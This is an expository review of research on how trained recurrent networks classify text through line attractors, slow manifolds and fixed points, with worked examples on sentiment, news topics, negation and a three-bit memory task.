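$$(V r_1)\;\lambda_1^{k}\;(\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x)$$

This is the earlier formula for a single mode, with the readout applied. The number in the last bracket, called the input projection, measures how much of the word's push enters the slow mode. The network stores it along $r_1$, and $V r_1$ converts it into a change in the output.

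Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested each step of this mechanism. They classified words as positive, negative or neutral using the weights of a separate classifier based on word counts. At fixed points all along the line, the average input projection was large for positive words, large with the opposite sign for negative words, and close to zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector was much more closely aligned with the line than random directions were. The readout weights were also aligned with the line, so the state's position on it effectively gave the network's current prediction.

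### A short review, word by word

Suppose a network reads the invented review "Friendly staff, delicious noodles, horrible coffee" without the commas. Its state starts at position 0 on the line, and $\lambda_1 = 0.999$, which gives a time constant of about 1,000 tokens. At each token, the network multiplies the old position by 0.999 and adds the new word's input projection.

| Word | Input projection | Position on the line |
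|---|---|---|
| friendly | +0.6 | 0.600 |
| staff | 0 | 0.599 |
| delicious | +1.0 | 1.599 |
| noodles | 0 | 1.597 |
| horrible | −1.2 | 0.396 |
| coffee | 0 | 0.395 |

If $V r_1 = 2$ and the readout has no constant term, the output is 0.79, which corresponds to a 69% probability that the review is favourable. Rearranging the words would barely change the result, because a total that loses 0.1% per token is almost a plain sum.

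In longer texts, this loss can change the classification. Suppose a review opens with a word worth +1.0, continues with 173 neutral words and ends with a word worth −0.9. The plain sum is +0.1, but by the end the first word is worth only 0.84, so the network arrives at −0.06 and classifies the review as negative. The table also simplifies by using the same projections everywhere, whereas in the real LSTM the projections and the time constant vary somewhat with the position on the line.

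### Accuracy next to a bag of words

If $\lambda_1$ were exactly 1 and every word had the same input projection all along the line, the final output would be

$$y = d + \sum_{t} \beta(x_t), \qquad \beta(x) = (V r_1)(\ell_1^{\top} J^{\text{inp}} x)$$

This is the formula of a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and ignores their order. An ideal line attractor would therefore make a recurrent network equivalent to one of the simplest text classifiers there is. Maheswaranathan and colleagues included such a classifier in their comparison of test accuracies:

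| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

Only five of the twelve networks did better than the bag-of-words model, none of them on IMDB. The GRU and the LSTM led by about half a percentage point or less on the Treebank. If the test set was the standard one, with about 1,800 clearly positive or negative sentences, the sampling error is nearly one point, so these leads could easily be due to chance. Only the gated networks on Yelp had a clear advantage, of 1.7 to 2.5 points.

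Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote in their discussion that the gated networks did a few percentage points better than the bag of words, and they suspected an undiscovered mechanism for phrases such as "not bad". In their table, the gated networks have this advantage only on Yelp. The results on the other two collections give no good evidence that the networks did anything useful beyond adding up words.

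The table also suggests a less surprising explanation for the agreement between designs, which is that the task requires part of the mechanism whatever the design. A network that reads one word at a time and performs as well as a bag-of-words model has to keep something close to the running total in its hidden state, and neutral words must leave that total almost unchanged. Any successful network will therefore have a range of hidden states that store different totals and hold them for a long time.

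But the task doesn't fully determine the mechanism. A network could store the total while the rest of its state keeps moving, for instance as the size of an oscillation. Yet a great many of these networks used a nearly stationary line, with the readout running along it. This is a finding about training, though a more modest one than if many equally good strategies had been available.

### Twelve networks and one exception

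The exception is the vanilla network trained on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and colleagues called the agreement between networks a "near-universality" and referred readers to the appendix for another solution in a vanilla RNN. According to a caption there, the network has an unstable oscillation, visible in the distribution of its hidden states. In general, such an oscillation arises when a pair of complex eigenvalues has magnitude above 1. The state then spirals outwards until the squashing function stops its growth.

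They didn't establish what the oscillation does. It may be in directions the readout ignores, with the total stored elsewhere, or it may interfere with the total. This network was the least accurate of the four on Yelp and slightly less accurate than the bag of words. That could be due to interference, but it fits equally well with a vanilla network that adds up words properly but cannot handle phrases. They reported no oscillation in the vanilla networks trained on IMDB and the Treebank, so the vanilla architecture doesn't always produce one.

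With only one network per combination, we can't tell how often vanilla networks trained on Yelp oscillate as this exception does. Choosing the most accurate network for each combination could also have made the networks look more alike than they usually are. If line attractors give slightly better accuracy than other solutions, this selection will tend to favor them, even when training often finds something else.

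Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks by eye. The appendix shows the same eight kinds of plot for each network, and the claim of universality rests on how similar the plots look, not on a numerical distance between networks. One of the paper's conference referees pointed out that the plots differ. The input projections of positive and negative words were more widely separated in some designs than in others, and time constants varied along a single line. Of the LSTM and the vanilla network trained on the Treebank, the more accurate one seemed to have less separated projections. So the networks share the layout of their slow states and the roles of their eigenvectors, but the sizes of these quantities differ.

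It is also unclear how completely the linear picture describes the LSTM, because its linearised version has an error of about 10% per step and performs badly over whole reviews. Such errors matter more with a line attractor because an error along the line persists, as a word's effect does, while an error in a fast mode soon fades. If the approximation shifts the position by 0.01 in the same direction at each of 175 steps, the total shift, even with the slight decay, is about 1.6, which is more than the largest projection in the invented review.

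Maheswaranathan and colleagues also defended the linear account by training a linear model directly on the task. It was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linear integration is enough for most of the task. They attributed the failure of the linearised LSTM to accumulated error rather than a lack of expressive power. This is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that the LSTM does the task in the same way as the linear model.

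The remedy proposed in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* is to train a network together with a linear system that changes its point of expansion as the state moves. When run for whole trials of a three-bit memory task, the linear system made much less error than the usual method made in one-step predictions. But the training also penalised the network for diverging from the linear system. The method therefore produces networks that a linear account fits well, and can't show how well that account fits an ordinary sentiment classifier.

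### Why the line is only approximate

An exact line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point along its length, and almost any change to the weights destroys it. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate this with two units that inhibit each other in continuous time:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+$$

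The dot stands for the rate of change, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Every state with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and neither unit negative is a fixed point. The eigenvalues are 0 along this line and −2 across it. In continuous time, an eigenvalue of 0 means that a change in that direction persists, as an eigenvalue of 1 does in networks that update in discrete steps.

Weakening the inhibition by 1%, so that each unit receives $[1 - 0.99x]_+$ from the other, changes the eigenvalue along the line to −0.01. The line of fixed points collapses to a single stable one, where both units are at about 0.50. Strengthening the inhibition by 1% changes the eigenvalue to +0.01 and leaves three fixed points. The midpoint is a saddle, and the state drifts to one of two stable points, (1, 0) or (0, 1).

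The difference is small over a short time. If the stored value $x_1 - x_2$ starts at 0.6, then after 10 units of time it is still 0.60 in the exact network, 0.54 in the one with weaker inhibition and 0.66 in the one with stronger inhibition. After 1,000 units of time, the value is lost in the network with weaker inhibition, and only its sign remains in the one with stronger inhibition.

Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem that Neil Fenichel proved in the 1970s. If a line of fixed points has finite length and nearby states converge on it at a definite rate, a sufficiently small change to the dynamics leaves a line close to the old one. States still converge on this new line, then drift slowly along it. The same holds for rings and surfaces, and the line, ring or surface that remains is called a slow manifold. They also derived a converse: for any slow manifold with a top speed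 of $\eta$, some change to the dynamics no larger than $\eta$ turns it into an exact continuous attractor. The top speed therefore measures how far a network is from having an exact continuous attractor. It also limits forgetting, since the average error in the stored value after a time $t$ is at most $t\eta$.

This helps make sense of the threshold that Maheswaranathan and colleagues set for fixed points, $q < 10^{-8}$. At a point that meets it, a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per token, so over a review of 175 tokens it would drift by less than 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their 500 points might include only one or three true fixed points, but that would make no difference for reviews of ordinary length, because the state changes slowly enough at all of them.

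An eigenvalue can also be close to 1 because of the network's design rather than its training. For the single unit discussed earlier, a constant update gate $g$ changes the slope from $\mu$ to $g + (1-g)\mu$. With $g = 0.999$, any $\mu$ between 0 and 1 gives a slope between 0.999 and 1. In a vanilla unit, training has to bring $\mu$ itself into that narrow range.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2020), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, reached a similar conclusion for large networks with random weights. As the update gate becomes more like a switch, many eigenvalues gather near the value at which activity persists. This happens over a wide range of weights and without special symmetries, but the network fully reaches this state only in the limit of a perfect switch. Can and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and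 LSTMs*, found that the GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate create slow modes in untrained networks.

This weakens one part of the evidence from 2019. The comparison between trained and untrained LSTMs measured how widely their states spread, not their time constants, so some of the slow modes in the gated networks may have existed before training. But random weights can't explain the rest of the mechanism, because only training can make "delicious" and "horrible" push the state in opposite directions along a line aligned with the readout.

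A GRU also cannot contain an infinitely long line attractor, because the long-run state of each unit lies between −1 and 1. When Jordan and colleagues trained a two-unit GRU to imitate a line attractor, its slow points covered only a short distance, which the readout could stretch to the required length. A total that keeps growing eventually reaches the end of such a line. If the line ends at 3, for example, a review with ten words worth +1 followed by five worth −1 would move the state up to 3 and then down to −2. The network would call the review unfavourable, although its true sum is +5.

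### Same slow line, different fixed points

If small changes in the weights can turn a line into one fixed point or three, networks that store a value equally well may differ in fixed-point topology. Ságodi and colleagues tested this with networks that had to store an angle, for which the natural shape is a ring. One task was to remember a target's direction on a circle, and the other was to track a heading by adding up turns. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and vanilla RNNs with three different squashing functions, adding noise to the hidden state. There were ten networks of each kind at each of three sizes, from 64 to 256 units.

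They report that all the solutions had a slow manifold of the right shape, although they described the details only for a representative set. The fixed points on the ring varied greatly between networks. Most networks had alternating stable points and saddles, in different numbers, but a few had no fixed points there and instead moved slowly around closed loops.

In the heading task, networks with different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well over the 256 steps of training but diverge in performance after that. The angle eventually drifts to the nearest stable point, so a network with few stable points makes larger errors than one with many. These networks would count as different mechanisms if compared by their graphs of fixed points and transitions, but as the same mechanism if compared by their slow manifolds. The slow manifold is the better guide for texts about as long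 as those in training, but the fixed points matter more for much longer texts.

Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge some of the causes of this agreement. Noise during training favours states that pull the network back after a disturbance, and a linear readout rules out some solutions based on oscillation. Their conclusion covers angles rather than sentiment, so it supports the idea behind the 2019 result but does not replicate it.

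Later studies found the same difference between the ideal and the trained network. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined a network trained to make context-dependent decisions, which had a known "line attractor". In one case, it resolved the line into two stable points, an unstable point between them and the paths that connect the three, as in the two-unit example with stronger inhibition. *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (2025) shows that an exact continuous attractor has a zero eigenvalue, while an approximate one has a clear gap between the eigenvalues near zero and the rest. In the Yelp LSTM, the gap was about tenfold between the time constants of the slowest mode and the next.

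A network's design can affect how good the approximation is. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) examined networks with divisive normalisation, in which the network's pooled activity scales down each unit's response. When these networks had to remember a target's location, the top speed along their slow manifolds was only about 0.001 to 0.0001, and similar manifolds appeared across random seeds and network sizes.

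### Repetitions and causal tests

Few studies have directly repeated the sentiment result. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, two of the original authors again found a line attractor in a GRU trained on Yelp. They found another in a GRU trained on an invented language in which each word had a whole-number score from −2 to 2, so the correct running total was known at every step.

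Other works cite the result more than they test it. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* describes integration dynamics as qualitatively the same across several recurrent designs, but cites earlier papers for this claim. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) and its successor, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), restate the finding for two-class sentiment and apply the same tools to sorting users' requests by purpose, a task with more than two classes.

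Stronger support for the roles of the eigenvectors comes from a quite different task. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* studied networks, from ten random initialisations, that answer questions about causes and effects in small causal graphs. The networks had a separate line attractor for each question. As in the Yelp LSTM, the left eigenvectors determined which inputs moved the state, and the right eigenvectors determined the direction it moved.

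This evidence is largely descriptive. One causal test on the sentiment networks would be to shift the hidden state along the line halfway through a review and check whether the final output changes by the predicted amount. A shift of the same size across the line should fade within a few tokens. An interchange intervention would go further by replacing the state's position on the line with its position from another review. The 2019 study includes neither test, and nobody seems to have published either for all four designs.

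Researchers have done causal tests on related systems. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a recurrent language model whose activity followed the sentiment of a review. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), they fixed the unit at zero or one while the model was writing, and human judges rated the resulting text as negative or positive accordingly. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a single direction that captures most of the sentiment information in several large language models, and showed by intervening on it that it affects the output, including on texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. These results show that networks use a one-dimensional code for sentiment, but they don't show that a line of slow states holds the value in place, which is the distinctive claim about recurrent classifiers.

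In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues addressed that claim more directly in mice. They studied neurons in the hypothalamus whose activity resembles a line attractor during aggressive encounters, and reported causal evidence for one. The missing test on sentiment classifiers would not be hard to run, because researchers can disturb the units of an artificial network far more easily than neurons in a mouse.

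The closest existing test changes the text instead of the hidden state. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the test reviews before giving them to the Yelp GRU. If the network only added up words, shuffling would have little effect, since order would matter only through the slight decay. Accuracy fell by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words model. Most of the GRU's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on word order, as expected from a line attractor. The rest depends on phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the value of the next.

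## How the training texts change the mechanism

A network that only has to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones can keep one running total of the evidence, stored as a position along a line. Sorting news by topic or predicting a star rating may take more than one total. Training networks on different texts can therefore show whether they still add up evidence word by word, and whether the slow states that hold the evidence still form the same shape.

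Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, studied both questions with LSTMs, GRUs and UGRNNs, but not vanilla networks. They used five collections:

| Collection | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | news summaries | 3 or 4 topics, one per text | 35 |
| DBPedia | encyclopedia abstracts | 3 or 4 categories, one per text | 56 |
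| Yelp | business reviews | 3 or 5 star ratings | 143 |
| Amazon | product reviews | 3 or 5 star ratings | 86 |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 2 or 3 emotions, in any combination | 16 |

On every collection, the networks added up evidence along a few slow modes. The shape of the slow states varied with the labels.

### Three topics on a triangle

Aitken and colleagues expected a network with three topics to use three dimensions, one for each topic's score. It used two. The reason is the softmax function, which turns the scores $s_1, \ldots, s_N$ into probabilities:

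$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same and depend only on the differences between scores.

Suppose the topics are Sports, Business and Science, and a network reads the invented headline "Football club shares fall before cup final". "Football" and "cup" each add 1 to the Sports score, "shares" adds 1 to the Business score, and the other words add nothing.

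| After the word | Scores (Sports, Business, Science) | Scores minus their average |
|---|---|---|
| football | (1, 0, 0) | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) |
| shares | (1, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0.33, −0.67) |
| cup | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, −1) |

The final scores give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and scores of (12, 11, 10) would give the same probabilities. The numbers in the last column always sum to zero, so they describe points on a plane. On this plane, a word about sport moves the state by (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). Words about business and science move it equally far, at 120° to the sports direction and to each other, so one word on each topic brings the state back to where it was. Ten words about sport would take the state to (6.67, −3.33, −3.33), which is one corner of an equilateral triangle. Ten words about business or ten about science would take it to the other two corners, and every other ten-word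 text ends inside the triangle or on its edge.

In the GRU that Aitken and colleagues trained on three news topics, the hidden states filled a rough triangle, with one readout vector pointing to each corner. The word "football" pushed the state towards the Sports corner by about the same amount from anywhere in the triangle, and most words hardly moved it. Two modes lasted about as long as a typical text, while nearly all the others faded within a few words.

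With $N$ topics there are $N-1$ independent differences, and the shape is a simplex, which is a line for two topics (the two-class line attractor), a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. To test this without the complications of real language, Aitken and colleagues invented a language with one evidence word per class and one neutral word, and labelled each text with the class that had the most evidence words. They trained networks on up to ten classes, from ten random initialisations each. In every case, $N-1$ dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance.

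### Star ratings and overlapping labels

The networks trained on Yelp and Amazon star ratings used two dimensions, although five exclusive classes would allow up to four. In the five-star Yelp network, two dimensions accounted for over 98% of the variance, and the readout vectors fanned out across the plane in order from one star to five.

Aitken and colleagues could predict this from the texts alone. They counted how often each word occurred in the texts of each class, giving each word a list of $N$ counts. They then used singular value decomposition to find how many dimensions these lists varied along. For star ratings, two dimensions explained more than 95% of the variation. A word that is common in four-star reviews tends to be fairly common in three-star and five-star reviews too, so the five counts don't vary independently.

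They interpreted the two dimensions as sentiment and intensity, and built a second artificial language in which each word has a value for both. "Awesome" has a sentiment of 2 and an intensity of 1, "good" has 1 and −0.5, and "okay" has 0 and −2. A text's totals are the sums of its words' values. A text with one "awesome" and a text with two "good"s both have a total sentiment of 2, but their total intensities are 1 and −1, so the first gets five stars and the second gets four. A text with only one "okay" gets three. Networks trained on this language had planes much like those of networks trained on real reviews.

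This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Aitken and colleagues designed the language after seeing the plane. They also tried a language with sentiment alone, in which five ratings were five equal sections of a single scale. The slow states still spread over a plane, although with three ratings they mostly formed a bent line. Part of the bend comes from the readout, which had no constant terms in these experiments and so could divide a straight line through the origin into only two classes. So a plane alone doesn't prove that a network tracks intensity. The effects of single words are better evidence. In the Yelp network, "horrible" pushed the state in a different direction from "poor", whereas a single scale would have "horrible" push it further in the same direction.

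When labels can occur together, a network has to track a separate score for each one. If "admiration" and "approval" were exclusive, it would need only the difference between their scores, and strong evidence for both would look the same as no evidence for either. If a comment can have both labels, the network has to distinguish these cases. Aitken and colleagues found a square of slow states for these two emotions, and a cube for three independent labels in an artificial language. Three line attractors at right angles to one another would form such a cube. If the eight combinations of three labels were treated as eight exclusive classes, the simplex rule would call for seven dimensions instead of three.

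With three real emotions, the slow states were mostly flat. Aitken and colleagues suspected this was because few comments in GoEmotions have more than one of the labels. With two emotions, they had resampled the data so that all four label combinations were equally common, which was important for getting the square.

### When networks use fewer dimensions

The dimension depends on the penalty on large weights during training as well as on the texts. As Aitken and colleagues increased this penalty, the plane for star ratings collapsed to a line and then to a state with no slow modes. Accuracy dropped sharply at each collapse. The line resembled the one in two-class networks, except that the readout divided it into five sections. The networks without slow modes still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how. With a weaker penalty than in the main experiments,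 the slow states extended beyond two dimensions, although the top two dimensions still nearly separated the ratings.

The architecture also mattered in one case. On four news topics, LSTMs and GRUs formed a tetrahedron, but UGRNNs always seemed to form a square. This may be a difference of degree, because LSTMs and GRUs also collapsed to a square under a heavier penalty.

With a square, the network stores two numbers instead of three, which causes mistakes only on certain texts. Suppose Sports is opposite Business and World is opposite Science, so the network stores the differences Sports − Business and World − Science. A text with scores of 3 for Sports, 2 for Business, 2 for World and 0 for Science should count as Sports. The differences are 1 and 2, so the network chooses World. Such errors are rare if the topics at opposite corners seldom appear in the same text.

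Networks of all three designs tended to have their opposite corners arranged that way. Among 30 collapsed networks, ten of each design, 26 put Sports opposite Business, four put it opposite Science and Technology, and none put it opposite World. Random placement would have given about ten of each. In a separate bag-of-words model, a word's evidence for Sports correlated at −0.81 with its evidence for Business, at −0.61 with its evidence for Science and Technology, and only weakly negatively with its evidence for World. So the statistics of the texts predict which information the networks discard as well as how many dimensions they use. This result is some of the best evidence that the three gated designs respond to data in the same way, because it covers many training runs and tests a prediction that could easily have failed.

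The simplex rule was less accurate for users' requests to voice assistants. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* examined vanilla networks, GRUs and LSTMs trained on SNIPS, a collection of requests with seven purposes, in nearly equal numbers. The rule predicts six dimensions, but at one network size the GRU and the vanilla network needed only four to reach 95% of the variance, and the LSTM needed five. The number also changed with the size of the hidden layer and of the word vectors. These networks did depart from the rule, because a regular simplex for seven classes would spread its variance equally over six dimensions, and four would hold only 67%. One plausible reason is that a request to play a song contains few words about weather or restaurants, so the network can do without some of the comparisons, as it can with news topics arranged in a square.

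An earlier paper on the same networks, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, reports a few separate attractors rather than a continuous sheet of slow states. Two vanilla networks had four and five attractors, two GRUs had three and five, and each network also had between four and sixteen saddles. Although the fixed-point topology varied, the final states in all three designs formed seven clusters, each closely aligned with one readout vector.

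The contrast with the news networks may come partly from how the studies defined a fixed point. For the triangle found with three news topics, Aitken and colleagues accepted states that moved per step by up to 0.1 divided by the text length, or about 0.003 for 35-word texts. The SNIPS study accepted only states that moved by less than about 0.00014. Some states near the triangle's corners moved even more slowly than the rest, and a search with the stricter threshold might have returned only those.

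Unbalanced classes distort the shape further. In ATIS, a collection of questions about flights, a single purpose accounts for almost 74% of the examples, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* reports that the clusters for rare purposes degrade. The tidy shapes also depended on balanced classes in GoEmotions.

### How "not" changes the next word

Adding up fixed word values can't capture the meaning of "not bad", whatever the shape of the slow states. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* describes how gated networks solve this. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo began with the artificial language of whole-number word scores and added two modifiers: one like "extremely", which doubled the value of the next word, and one like "not", which reversed the values of the next four words.

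In a GRU trained on this language, modifiers pushed the state off the line attractor rather than along it. Away from the line, the same word had a different effect, because the input Jacobian depends on the state. If $h_{\text{mod}}$ is the state after a modifier and $w$ is the vector of readout weights, a following word $x$ changes the output by approximately

$$w^{\top} J^{\text{inp}}(h_{\text{mod}})\, x$$

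Two tanh units are enough to show how this can work. Suppose the readout adds their activities, and "good" adds 0.2 to the first unit's input and −0.1 to the second's. When both units are on the steep part of their curves, with slopes near 1, "good" raises the output by about 0.1. If "not" has pushed the first unit onto the flat part of its curve, where the slope is 0.1, "good" changes the output by $0.02 - 0.1 = -0.08$, which reverses its effect. If "extremely" has pushed the second unit onto the flat part instead, the change is $0.2 - 0.01 = 0.19$, nearly double the original effect.

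A modifier's effect lasts longer when the state returns to the line more slowly. In the trained GRU, "extremely" excited a mode that decayed almost immediately, while "not" excited a slower, oscillating pair of modes. The state therefore stayed off the line for one word after "extremely" and four after "not", as the task required. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed these modes from the state after the modifier, the modifier no longer affected a following "bad".

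Real reviews don't label which words are modifiers, so researchers looked for them in a GRU trained on Yelp by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian. The words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two" and "poisoning". Two dimensions accounted for 96% of the displacement off the line. Words like "not" pushed the state to one side of this plane, and words like "extremely" pushed it to the other. The network's two leading principal components didn't capture these dimensions, so comparing networks by those components alone would miss the mechanism.

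The modifiers' effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 tokens in one dimension and 4.3 in the other. After ten tokens, only about 2% of the effect would remain in the first dimension and 10% in the second, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's statement that modifiers act for tens of tokens seems too high an estimate.

They also tested the context mechanism causally by removing the part of the hidden state in the modifier dimensions (three in this test) at every step. The network continued to add up sentiment but stopped responding to modifiers, and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. The line attractor in these classifiers still lacks a causal test of this kind.

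The GRU also gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state was not on the line and affected the opening words as "extremely" would. Words near the end counted for more because part of their effect had not yet faded when the review ended. Both effects were small. Taking the starting state out of the modifier plane made the GRU misclassify 68 more test reviews, and adding 50 blank tokens at the end made it misclassify 20 more.

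### How much of the advantage context explains

If modifiers and these effects at the start and end of a text explain the gated networks' advantage, a bag-of-words model that includes both should perform as well as they do. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built such a model. It had up to 400 modifier words, each with an effect that decayed exponentially, and it learned separate weights for modified words and for words near the start and end.

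| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| Bag of words with context | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 89.55% |
| UGRNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |

On Yelp, the additions recovered about 90% of the GRU's lead over the plain bag of words, and modifier words accounted for most of that. On IMDB, the GRU had almost no lead, and the model with context was more accurate than the GRU. The LSTM was about two points ahead of the bag of words there, and the additions recovered roughly 60% of its lead.

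The networks' Yelp accuracies are identical to those in the 2019 study, so the networks are presumably the same. On IMDB, the LSTM's accuracy rose from 86.93% to 91.59% between the two papers. The lack of any advantage on IMDB in 2019 was therefore partly due to training, at least for the LSTM.

On Yelp, a simple account of context is enough for most of the gain, and the removal test shows that the GRU needs the modifier dimensions. Together, these results are good evidence for the mechanism in one GRU. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo repeated the main analyses on an LSTM, with closely similar results, and report similar results for a UGRNN. The vanilla network had no clear modifier dimensions. Its accuracy didn't depend on word order, and "not" barely changed its response to "awesome". All of this detailed work used Yelp, so it is better evidence about the effect of changing the architecture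 than about the effect of changing the data.

### Vanilla networks and negation

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo attribute the vanilla network's failure to difficult training, and argue that it could implement the mechanism in principle. The two-unit example supports them, since it has no gates. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, offer a different explanation. They approximated each network's update by

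$$h_t \approx g(x_t) + A(x_t)\, h_{t-1}$$

where the vector $g$ and the matrix $A$ depend only on the current word. After "not bad", the state contains the term $A(\text{bad})\,g(\text{not})$, which belongs to the phrase rather than to either word. Longer phrases produce longer products. The matrix $A$ captures how a word changes the effect of the previous state, and the input Jacobian captures how the state changes the effect of a word. These are two descriptions of the same interaction.

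Sun and Lu trained networks on two-class sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and computed phrase scores for 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives, with and without "not". In GRUs and LSTMs, "not" generally reversed the scores of both kinds of adjective. Sun and Lu also trained simplified models that used only the approximate update. The models with the GRU's and LSTM's forms of $A$ learned negation, but the one with the vanilla form failed on negative adjectives. Sun and Lu suggest that the vanilla $A$ is not expressive enough. A word can only shrink the rows of one fixed matrix in the vanilla form, whereas gates allow more varied changes.

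An intermediate model, whose $A$ could also reverse the sign of a row, generally did better on negative adjectives. But its $A$ passed half of the old state through unchanged, which makes training easier, and it learned on longer texts where the vanilla form got stuck. The comparison therefore can't separate expressiveness from ease of training. Other results suggest that training matters a great deal. Sun and Lu's vanilla networks averaged 66.7% on IMDB, while the one Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained scored 89.55%. Since networks of the same design can differ this much, a failure to learn negation in either study isn't good evidence that vanilla networks can't learn it.

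### A change of texts after training

These studies trained a separate network on each collection and analysed it on texts from that collection. A harder test would be to give film reviews to a network trained on restaurant reviews. Its fixed points without input depend only on its weights, so the line and its slow modes would not change. But the word effects might be wrong. "Unpredictable" may count against a restaurant and in favour of a thriller, and the network would still add the value it learned from restaurant reviews. Accuracy could therefore fall even though the mechanism stayed the same.

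## Memory, oscillation and selective integration in thousands of networks

The sentiment study analysed one network for each combination of architecture and dataset, too few to show how often separate training runs learn the same mechanism. In their other 2019 paper, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks on three small tasks from neuroscience: storing three bits, producing sine waves, and adding up one noisy signal while ignoring another. They reported that different architectures had much the same fixed points but arranged their hidden states differently.

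Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the same four designs as before, with either tanh or ReLU as the activation function $\phi$. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units and one of four penalties on large weights, giving 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations. For each configuration, they searched for good training settings and then trained 30 networks from different random starting weights, or 2,880 networks per task. The networks they analysed all reached low error, so poor performance doesn't explain the differences between them.

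There were too many networks to compare their plots by eye, so the researchers computed distances between networks and used multidimensional scaling to draw them as a map, on which similar networks lie close together. If the GRUs form their own cluster on such a map, the architecture affects whatever the distance measures.

### Three stored bits

The memory task was the three-bit task that Sussillo and Barak gave their 1,000-unit network, with pulses arriving at random over 100 steps. In every design, the hidden states traced out the corners of a cube. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and saddles with one, two or three unstable directions.

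Three copies of the one-unit memory described earlier are enough to show where such saddles come from. Each unit follows

$$h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + 2p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the pulse on its line. Without pulses, each unit has fixed points at +0.859, 0 and −0.859, so the three units together have 27. The eight with no unit at 0 are stable and form the corners of a cube. Twelve have one unit at 0 and lie in the middle of the edges, with one unstable direction each. Six lie in the middle of the faces, with two unstable directions, and one lies at the centre, with three.

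Suppose the network holds the bits (+, +, −) and a pulse of −1 arrives on the second line. The first and third units stay where they are, and the second changes as follows:

| Step | Pulse | Second unit | Position of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.859 | at rest on the corner (+, +, −) |
| 1 | −1 | −0.612 | along an edge, past the saddle at 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.725 | moving away from the saddle |
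| 3 | 0 | −0.796 | approaching the next corner |
| 4 | 0 | −0.832 | closer still |
| 5 | 0 | −0.848 | almost at the corner (+, −, −) |

A pulse half as strong would bring the unit down only to +0.280, which is still on the original side of the saddle, so the unit would climb back to +0.859 and the bit would not change. The saddle therefore acts as a threshold. If the bit is already −1, another pulse of −1 pushes the unit to −0.997, and it then returns to −0.859. If pulses arrive on two lines at once, the state crosses a face of the cube instead of following an edge.

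In a trained network, the three bits share many units, and the arrangement may not be this tidy. Sussillo and Barak's network had 16 rather than 12 saddles with one unstable direction. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the trained networks using the graphs of fixed points and transitions described earlier. They found that the graphs differed much less across designs and activation functions than the geometry of the hidden states did.

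The task explains part of this agreement. A network that must report any of eight combinations until the next pulse arrives needs eight persistent states, and the boundary between the regions that lead to two stable points usually contains a saddle. But a network could instead hold each combination as a separate oscillation, and the networks that Qian and Pehlevan trained to avoid the usual solution kept no information at fixed points. Thousands of ordinary training runs still produced mostly one solution, though they could have produced a mixture.

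"Mostly" needs a qualification because the comparison left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up fewer than 288 of the 2,880. If most of these had the same design, up to two-fifths of that design's 720 networks could be missing, and the graphs would not show a real difference between designs.

### Sine waves on command

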